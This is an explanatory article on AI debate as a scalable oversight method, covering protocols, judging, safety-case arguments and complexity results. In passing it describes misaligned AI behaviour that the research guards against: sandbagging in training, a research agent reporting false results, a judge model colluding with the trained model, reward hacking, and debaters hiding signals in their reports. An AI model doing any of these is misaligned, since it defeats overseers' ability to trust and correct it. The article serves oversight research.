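# AI Debate and the Evidence Behind Its Verdicts

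## What is an AI debate, and what does its verdict consist of?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves.

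Developers often steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. This depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how far people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them on sight. Still other tasks have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be mistaken, and so may an objection to that criticism. In a debate, two opposing models continue this exchange until they reach something the person can decide.

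The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

### The rules of the game

The 2018 version has five steps:

1. Both models receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
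3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The reward is zero-sum: one model's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning.

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter. If the claim is true, a model's opponent will probably expose its lies, so honesty is the better strategy. If it is false for some kinds of questions, training on those questions rewards whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

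"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue over where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, which tells the judge little, since there may be a better destination. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought about passports and now favours Alice. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which reverses the judge's decision again.

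That is why the debate ends when a debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels certain. The judge could have felt quite sure of Bali before the passport came up. A debater who switches answers also loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in her second statement, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debaters leave out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers, and the time of year, because the theory treats a single well-contested line of argument as standing in for all the others.

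Experimenters have changed most of these rules. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue for, but later experiments usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They had three turns of at most 100 words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave the debaters different roles. The proposer offers a solution and the critic may agree or disagree with it, so both can win.

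### Two uses: training a model and settling an answer

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The models debate many times, and the judge's decisions serve as the rewards that shape them. After training, a model can be used without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues write that it suffices to stop after the second step, when the model has stated its answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the paper, likewise describes debate as a way to get a training signal, with no guarantee that the debaters will arrive at correct statements.

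Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give a recent example of this use in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback.) They trained one model to play both parts on competition-style mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as Alice and criticises one as Bob. A smaller model, which the training never updates, reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not her reasoning, so a right answer with a bad derivation should win. The reward is therefore a weaker model's averaged opinion about an answer. Training on it made the model exploit the judge's mistakes less than training without a critic did, but the reward does not measure whether the steps leading to the answer are correct.

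When debate is used only to train a system, it offers no assurance about any particular answer, even in theory. Buhl and colleagues, who work out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, aim to establish an upper bound on the proportion of its outputs that are misaligned. Their argument needs several unproved assumptions, including that the model does not deliberately underperform in training. A user who accepted the whole argument would know roughly how often the system goes wrong, but not whether a particular answer was one of those cases, and would have no debate about that answer to read.

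The second use is to hold a debate when someone wants an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates of this kind about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two models argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and the judge then read the transcript and picked one. This use leaves a record of the argument about the question being asked. Many experiments take this form even when training is the motive, because it takes fewer resources and seems a sensible first check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) give this justification in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and call such tests a proxy for debate's value as a training signal.

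### Debate before a judge and multi-agent discussion

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different procedure. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree. One problem is to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595. After reading this, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round it changes its answer to 595.

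Du and colleagues want participants to change their minds, whereas a debater who does so in the 2018 game forfeits. "Multi-agent discussion" is a clearer name for Du and colleagues' procedure, since the participants are trying to improve an answer together and none gains by defeating another.

Debates also differ in how they reach a verdict. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) lists several methods: consensus among 50%, 66% or 100% of the agents, voting schemes such as one in which each agent distributes up to 25 points among the answers, and, in some systems, a decision by a judge model. If a vote produces no decision within the allowed number of rounds, the first agent's solution stands. In a panel described in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of one model play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each copy issues its own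 verdict, and a fixed rule, rather than a judge, combines the three. Under this rule, a two-agent majority takes precedence over the skeptic's veto.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared multi-agent discussion with a majority vote over the agents' first answers, given before any of them had seen the others'. With five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, the best form of discussion 73.8% and a single copy 72.1%. Neither this poor result for discussion nor its successes elsewhere transfer to debate before a judge, where the debaters have opposed incentives and someone else decides.

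### Consultancy as the baseline

Researchers test what the opponent contributes to a debate by removing the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call this setup consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and the judge can ask questions, but no one argues for the other answer. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits on argument and quotation so that each round gave the judge as much material as a round of debate.

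Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF. In RLHF, a rater judges a fluent system that knows more than the rater does. If the rater cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the system to sound truthful. Consultancy exposes this danger by making the system dishonest half of the time.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the model is assigned the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may well be right more than half of the time, and Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, call consultancy a likely weak baseline for this reason. Researchers use two other baselines to address this problem. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself. Elasky and colleagues use this as their main comparison because it has no critic but doesn't force the model to defend something false. The other baseline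 is the judge answering the question without help, which debate beats much less consistently than it beats consultancy.

### What exists when the debate ends

A debate produces a transcript and a verdict. The transcript contains only what the debaters addressed to the judge. In the set-ups of Khan and colleagues and of both Google DeepMind teams, the models first reason in a private section that neither the judge nor the opponent sees.

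The verdict contains far less information than the debate. In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure that takes a statement and outputs a single bit, true or false. A choice between Alaska and Bali also carries at most one bit, however long the debate.

Some experimenters collect a confidence as well. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer and a number from 0 to 100, once before the debate and again after it. Michael and colleagues went further and gave their human judges a reason to report honestly. Judges stated a probability for each answer and received the score

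$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Leaving out the charge for extra rounds, a judge who put 95% on the right answer scores about −0.07, one who put 70% on it about −0.51, and one who put 95% on the wrong answer about −4.3. Overclaiming is expensive, so over many debates judges do best by stating what they actually believe. Scoring of this sort needs someone who knows the correct answer, which an experimenter does and a user with a hard question does not.

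A written rationale is the other common addition. The judge prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs a model to analyse the main arguments, evaluate the credibility of the sources and explain its reasoning, and then to print "True" or "False" in a set format. Khan and colleagues also collected explanations from human judges, and used the quality of those explanations to decide which annotators to keep. Readers can dispute the reasoning in a rationale, but it is the judge's own account of the decision, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it reflects how the judge reached the verdict.

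A verdict is verifiable if someone who trusts neither the debaters nor the judge could check it. A correct verdict may not be verifiable. Suppose, for example, that the holiday debate ends after Bob's reply about expedited passports and the judge picks Bali, but Bob was wrong and the service takes five weeks. The traveller turns out to have a valid passport already, so Bali was the better choice and the verdict is correct. But the statement that decided it was false, and a third party with only the transcript could not have discovered either fact. Accuracy figures measure how often judges are right on questions with known answers, not whether anyone could have confirmed a given verdict without the answer key.

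Researchers who want to replace free-form exchanges with explicit argument structures object to the same gap. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, accept that several rounds of debate among models help, but argue that the result "still carries the same problems as trusting the output of an LLM directly". Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, complain that most multi-agent systems produce only transient natural-language exchanges, which make it hard to tell which chain of reasoning drove the outcome. Both groups were introducing their own alternatives and focused mainly on multi-agent discussion, but the complaint applies equally to a transcript that a judge has read.

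A transcript can also be readable without being evidence. OpenAI's 2018 announcement describes a game for human players in which two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says that it shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The judge can understand everything they say, but any of it could be a lie. The judge can rely only on one pixel per debater, which the rules guarantee to be genuine. Irving and colleagues make the underlying point with a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads or tails is not useful if nobody ever reveals it.

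## What is missing when a debate ends in a verdict?

The complaint that a debate leaves outsiders little evidence to check takes several forms.

Cakar and Kristensson are concerned with trust in risk assessment reports written jointly by AI agents with different specialities. Other developers have tried to make such agents trustworthy by issuing them digital identity tokens, but a token only establishes which agent acted, not whether its reasoning is right. Cakar and Kristensson think debate doesn't solve this problem, since the reader must still take the agents' word for the result.

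Jin and colleagues want to know what went wrong when a panel of models gives a bad answer. A vote count doesn't show whether the majority started from a false premise, made a logical mistake or misunderstood the question. In their comparison of methods, they rate judged debate above voting for interpretability because people can read the transcript. But the transcript is unstructured, so readers have to search it for the point where the discussion turned towards the wrong answer.

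In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) write that "a debate transcript is prose, not data". They propose a standard record with separate fields for a model's claim, the evidence offered for it, the tests the claim failed and what is still missing. The record, which they compare to a flight recorder, would make reasoning easier to audit but would not make the model any more likely to be right. They leave the experimental test of the idea to future work.

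Even a very full record of a debate may not help show whether the verdict is correct. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) describes a simulated juvenile courtroom that logs everything the models write, including their private planning. The paper treats these transcripts as plausible explanations rather than objective evidence of correctness, because the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. That finding discredits only the stated confidence, but the same caution applies to the rest of the record, since even a complete log of what a model wrote does not establish that it was true.

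Supporters of debate concede part of this. Khan and colleagues limit their positive result to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and a judge who had not read the source could not tell. Michael and colleagues suggested in 2023 why debates may need little evidence. Judges have reason to distrust a consultant, who must therefore quote a lot. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. This saves the judge a lot of work, but an outsider benefits only if they trust that the opponent was able and willing to object.

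*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports 60 debates between different models, judged by a jury of AIs. The researchers set the jury's verdicts aside because, without human experts, they could not tell whether the verdicts were accurate. They relied instead on a test of overconfidence that requires no judge. A model debating a copy of itself has a 50% chance of winning, so if both copies expect to win, they are overconfident.

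### Five questions about one verdict

Someone who distrusts a verdict may be asking any of these questions:

1. Are the premises true?
2. Do they support the conclusion?
3. Did the opponent raise the best available objection?
4. Did the judge decide on the arguments, and not on style or prior belief?
5. Would another judge reach the same verdict?

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a mobile crane can safely cross a small bridge. Alice says it can, because the bridge's limit is 40 tonnes and the crane weighs 30. Bob replies that the crane has only two axles, and that a bridge can bear a total load and still crack under a single axle. Alice answers that the bridge also has a limit of 16 tonnes per axle, and the crane puts 15 on each. The judge rules for Alice. If the figures are right and the judge compared them, the answer to all five questions may be yes. But the answer to any one of them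 can be no while the answers to the other four are yes.

A verdict can rest on a false premise. The crane should not cross, because it weighs 45 tonnes with the counterweight that its papers leave out. Neither debater could have known about the counterweight. Bob made the best objection he had, Alice reasoned correctly from the listed weight, and any other judge would have agreed with her.

**A true premise may not support the conclusion.** Alice answers Bob that 30 tonnes leaves a margin of ten. That is true of the total weight, but the load on one axle could still be too high. A judge who knows no engineering may consider her answer honestly and accept it, and so may other judges like them.

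In this example, Bob at least found the gap. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes arguments so long that neither side could find a flaw by searching at random. A debater may then say that the argument contains flaws without being able to point to one. The judge learns little from this, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

**A missing objection.** The exchange is the same as the original, but a flood struck the bridge last winter. Bob should have asked whether the limits still apply, but he asked about axles instead. The verdict is right because an engineer happens to have renewed both limits after the flood, but the transcript would be the same if nobody had. Weak advocacy like Bob's is common. When human judges chose the wrong answer in Khan and colleagues' debates, the most frequent cause was a poor case from the debater defending the right one.

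**A verdict may not come from the arguments.** The judge might side with Alice because she sounds sure of herself, without comparing 15 with 16. A more careful judge would also have ruled for her. Elasky and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted the reasoning of AI judges. Some judges did their own work, such as tracing a program's code. Others took what the researchers call a shortcut, such as restating a debater's claim as if they had verified it. One model did this even when its verdict was correct.

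A recorded verdict may not reflect any decision. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes an experiment in which pairs of AI judges debated their verdicts. The software saved the verdicts but not the judges' full responses. When it could not read a first-round response, it entered "A" as the verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. Without rerunning the experiment, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from deliberation and how much from unreadable responses.

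**A judge who would disagree.** A second judge accepts every figure but thinks a margin of one tonne per axle is too thin, and rules against crossing. Both judges based their rulings on the arguments. Khan and colleagues likewise found that AI judges differed in accuracy on the same debates. Even agreement among judges would be weak evidence that a verdict is right, since every judge would have approved the crane with the missing counterweight.

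Real systems can answer only some of these questions. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes one that calculates its verdict from scored arguments by a fixed rule, so the verdict depends only on those scored arguments. But the arguments may be wrong or incomplete, and the system retrieves no outside evidence to check them against.

Measuring accuracy doesn't answer the questions either. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) broke models' responses into single claims and scored how well the supplied evidence supported them. In one form of debate among models, accuracy was 88% of its level without debate, while the evidence score was 43% lower. Shin mainly studied multi-agent discussion, so these figures can't be used as rates for debates before a judge, but they illustrate how an answer can remain correct while the reasoning behind it becomes less well supported.

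### Why a training signal may not need proof

Defenders of debate can reply that these demands are misplaced. Training includes a great many debates, and each verdict changes the model only slightly, so the result depends on which strategy wins most often over the whole run.

Suppose a judge picks the honest debater over a dishonest one 70% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Three in ten verdicts are wrong and none comes with a proof, but honesty is still the better strategy in every debate because it is more likely to win. Now suppose the judge is still wrong in 30% of debates, but all the mistakes are in debates about statistics, where the judge believes whichever debater quotes more figures. The judge's overall accuracy is the same, but training now teaches the model to lie about statistics.

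Buhl and colleagues rely on this difference. They expect random errors by the judge to wash out during training, and ask only for a limit on systematic ones. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

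1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction below a limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The judge matters most to the claim that honesty wins at equilibrium. Since developers can't compare the system's answers with the truth, Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure called *M*. It would work through every possible argument and counterargument and consult a judge at the end of each line of argument. Nobody could run *M* in practice. A debate follows only one line, but if the debaters are good, its result is evidence of what *M* would have found, much as one game of Go between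 strong players is evidence of which moves were best.

This helps only if *M* is usually right. For that, people's judgments must not be systematically far from the truth. And because a model will stand in for those people as the judge in most debates, the model's judgments must not be systematically far from theirs.

A developer could test the human judges in trial debates, for instance by comparing their verdicts in mathematics with known answers. But good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers, and it is unclear how much bias would be acceptable. The stand-in model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

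Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer and persuade a weaker judge of it, in which case training would amplify a mistake the model already makes. They therefore want experimenters to measure this as well as accuracy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that debate cannot work if an honest debater has no efficient way to counter arguments made in bad faith.

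Shin makes the more basic objection that if each round of a discussion depends only on the text of the round before, information about the original evidence cannot be expected to increase and may be lost. He thinks this undermines safety proposals such as Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which he reads as assuming that debate converges on the truth. But his theorem doesn't apply to debaters who can return to the source at every turn, as Khan and colleagues' debaters could, and he proves separately that reintroducing the evidence avoids the loss. Buhl and colleagues also rely on rewards that make honesty the winning strategy and on judges without large systematic errors, rather than expecting discussion alone to lead to the truth.

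The reply therefore works for training if those conditions hold. A wrong or unexplained verdict is not by itself a reason not to train a model by debate.

### When someone has to rely on one verdict

The reply depends on the stakes being low. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes when we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour over a long period matters, and developers have time to collect more data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

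Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of at most 1%, so that the expected number of errors is at most ten. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions, the agent will make that many in at most one run in five, even if its errors cluster, and practically never if they are independent. But if a single bad action is enough, an agent with a 1% error rate and independent errors is almost certain to commit one.

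An engineer deciding whether to send the crane on its one trip across the bridge can still take some comfort from a good track record, as a patient does from a reliable medical test. In one set of Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. But the engineer has to assume that the question about the bridge resembles the questions in that experiment, and cannot tell whether this verdict is among the 6% that are wrong.

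Many users are in the engineer's position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that once a model is in use, the job of overseeing it often falls to a user who must accept or reject what it says. With no opponent to point out what the model left out, the user is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

A single judgment can also carry very high stakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that carry out safety research and help assess whether a new system is safe. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system, and it might be too late to retrain the system once someone caught the mistake. The paper also questions whether existing debate protocols can combine correlated evidence correctly. Three reassuring tests that share a flaw may be mistaken for three independent reasons for confidence.

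Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case does not cover situations where a few errors can do great harm. In those situations, the claim that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome fails by definition, and developers can no longer count on retraining to keep the error rate down. Even in their low-stakes setting, they want a stricter check on the agent's finished research papers. A separately trained "checker" model debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate ends with the paper judged true.

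Repeating a debate protects against chance errors. If a false paper has a one-in-ten chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of passing five. But if the judge cannot detect that paper's flaw, the paper will pass all five.

Buhl and colleagues add that a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading might also get through. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the same concern about debates. Debaters can lead a judge to the right verdict using only accurate statements, but choose and frame those statements to influence later judgments. Alice could truthfully mention that heavy cranes have crossed the bridge for thirty years. The verdict on this crane would be correct, but the engineer might check the next one less carefully.

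## What does a debate transcript prove?

The case for an answer is usually much larger than anything a judge can read, because every point has possible replies and each reply has replies of its own. Irving and colleagues picture this as a tree, with the question at the root and each possible debate as one path from the root to a tip. The answer depends on the whole tree, so a transcript, which records one path, contains only part of the reason for it.

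A debate transcript follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but that path can still be evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do, recommends a move. Only a player of about its own strength could judge the move directly. But a second copy of the program can play against it until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. The game leaves out almost every possible continuation, but if both copies played perfectly, the loser could not have won by playing differently against the same opponent.

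The record of the game doesn't establish that the players played perfectly. Two beginners could produce a record of the same length with an equally clear final score, and it would provide little evidence of how good the opening move was.

Irving and colleagues also explain why one path can be short. Most long arguments are long because they branch, and a debate follows only one branch. Others have many steps in a row. A debater can shorten these by stating what the first half establishes and letting the opponent choose which half to dispute. Repeating this narrows a chain of a million steps to a single step in about 20 rounds.

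### What a perfect debate could decide

Computer scientists have a precise way of describing how much an opponent adds. They sort problems into classes by the resources it takes to solve them:

- **P** contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.
- **NP** contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a "yes" once someone supplies the right evidence, called a witness. A completed sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to complete.
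- **PSPACE** contains the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example.

The judge in Irving and colleagues' analysis, who outputs only true or false, is a fast program, *H*. Working alone on a question *q*, *H* can handle the problems in P. If a model supplies a witness *x*, *H* can handle those in NP, where the answer is "yes" if

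$$\exists x\; H(q,x),$$

which means "there is an *x* such that *H* accepts". With an opponent, the condition becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

or "there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H* accepts". In the holiday debate, *x* is Alice's destination and *y* is any other destination Bob might name. If the judge can rank any two places, Alice can be sure of winning this short debate only by naming the best one, because Bob will beat anything else with something better. The judge never has to search through every destination, since Bob does the searching.

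Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

The main theorem of the 2018 paper is that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer, using a number of statements that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The two-line proof uses the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula like this one. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and *H* evaluates the result. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob chooses; otherwise, Bob can win whatever Alice chooses.

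The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They use the analogy to suggest that a weak judge need not limit what strong debaters can be trained to answer.

### Counting primes by debate

A program can quickly test whether one number is prime, but counting all the primes in a large range is much harder. Irving and colleagues use this problem to illustrate the theorem. In a small version, there are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. At each turn she must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

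| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and she loses when the judge divides it by 3. She could have put the error elsewhere, but she could not have removed it, because correct totals for the two halves cannot add up to a wrong total for the whole. The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 halvings.

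An outsider who reads this transcript can confirm that 15 is 3 × 5, so at least one of Alice's statements is false. The outsider cannot conclude from this that her total of seven primes is wrong. If Alice had correctly said six but divided them into three and three, Bob could have led her to 15 in the same way, and she would have lost with the right answer. Her loss is evidence against her total only if she was skilled enough to defend a correct one.

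A win for Alice establishes even less, since an honest win shows only that the branch Bob chose was sound. Suppose she says there are six primes, four in the lower half and two in the upper. Bob disputes the upper half and follows it down to 13, which is prime. The judge now knows that 13 is prime and that Alice's sums add up, but nobody has examined the lower half.

A dishonest Alice can win in the same way. She says the answer is seven, with four in the lower half and three in the upper, and Bob carelessly disputes the lower half. Everything she says from then on can be true. The outsider would find no mistake in the part of the argument the debate explored.

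A certificate proves a claim no matter who found it or whether anyone tried to object. For example, the equation 3 × 5 = 15 proves that 15 is not prime. The witness *x* in the formula for NP is also a certificate. But once the formula includes "for every *y*", the transcript contains only the *y* that Bob chose, and the reader has to trust that he had no better one. The obvious certificate for a count of primes is a list of them all, which becomes too long to read as the count grows.

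Some transcripts do contain a certificate that the judge doesn't read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how few bits of a debate a judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation, or gate, in a computation. Bob either accepts the record or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which together take at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation with *s* gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

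An outsider could check such a debate without trusting Bob by reading all million values, but the judge, who reads only 23 bits, has to trust him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide, and the judge still reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But for the hardest of these problems, Alice's record covers only the steps for judging the one debate that took place and still omits the tree of other possible debates. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters.

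### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the small example, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the mistake. With a range of a trillion numbers, he might know that the total is wrong without knowing the count for either half. If only one claim at the tips of the tree is false and he picks a half at random each time, he will reach that claim about once in a trillion debates.

*Debate update* describes experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which people debated physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string, before a human judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judge, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To deal with evasive answers, for example, they made the debaters state explicit claims and then debate one of them in the next round. To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent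 saved earlier in the debate, who did not know what had happened since.

"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports finding no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can construct one without knowing where its flaw is. The debater chooses a reasonable-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough that granting it helps support the answer even if it is false. After many repetitions, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has been granted enough false ones to defend almost anything. An honest opponent with the same knowledge cannot tell which subclaims are false either.

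*Debate update* illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says it has no smaller prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a test that proves the number has factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But knowing which one to dispute at every stage would amount to finding the factors.

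It doesn't help the honest debater to say that the other proof has a mistake somewhere, since the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. A judge who checks steps at random will probably find no mistake in either proof, because every step of the honest proof is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes doubts that this case would defeat a debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that someone would have found any mistake in such a manageable proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. Two of them had around 30 statements each before the debaters had expanded half of the tree, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest side.

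Experts don't always know things through arguments they could write down. An engineer may be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience with similar cases. To convince a layperson, she has to build a different and much longer argument, and her experience may not help her find a mistake in it.

*Debate update* concludes that if the debaters can only solve problems in P, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where a single prover sends a written proof and the checker may use random numbers to test it. This removes most of the advantage that the PSPACE theorem gave debate, because MA is close to NP, where a judge can already check a certificate without an opposing debater. For larger arguments, the judge would need a reason to think that the debaters could have found a flaw if there was one.

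### Making Alice write out every step

Theorists have since looked for rules that work when the debaters' computing power is limited. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, so called because both the debaters and the judge can do their part efficiently. The question has to come with instructions for answering it, which may include consulting a person at some steps. Alice claims that following the instructions gives "yes" with a probability of at least two-thirds. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* sets out the rules:

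1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is a 1.
2. The debaters together produce a random number that neither can control, and use it with Alice's probability to fix the bit.
3. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate and disputes her probability.
4. If he disputes it, the judge examines that step alone, by sampling its outcome many times. Alice wins if her figure was close enough. If Bob never objects, the final bit is the verdict.

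Bob can find a flaw here without any special insight, by carrying out each step himself and comparing the result with Alice's. But Alice has to be able to write out the whole argument, which rules out the huge trees that made debate attractive. The judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but the formula in the proof still requires millions of samples of the disputed step, even for a computation that is not very sensitive to errors.

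*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* uses this protocol to quantify what else a transcript may convey. Alice's probabilities only have to be close to the truth, and in the same insensitive case the judge tolerates an error of up to 1/600. If the true probability is 0.5, she can report 0.501 or 0.499 and still win, so her choice between them can signal something unrelated to the question. The information she can convey grows with the square of the deviation and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while a small deviation doesn't change her chance of winning.

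The paper proposes comparing Alice's reports across several rounds to check whether they consistently lean in one direction. This makes more work for the judge and leaves Alice less room to hide messages, but the transcript could still contain some.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes a protocol for arguments too large to write out. Bob only has to state how likely he thinks each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

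1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim under discussion into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim under discussion, and Alice breaks it down in turn.
5. In each round, the judge compares Bob's new estimates with the one he gave earlier for the claim they support. If they don't fit together, and Alice correctly predicted the direction of the error, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses and he gains. If she called his estimate about right, neither gains.
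6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining subclaim is true, and the debaters gain or lose in the same way.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round, and the payment also depends on the size of Bob's error.

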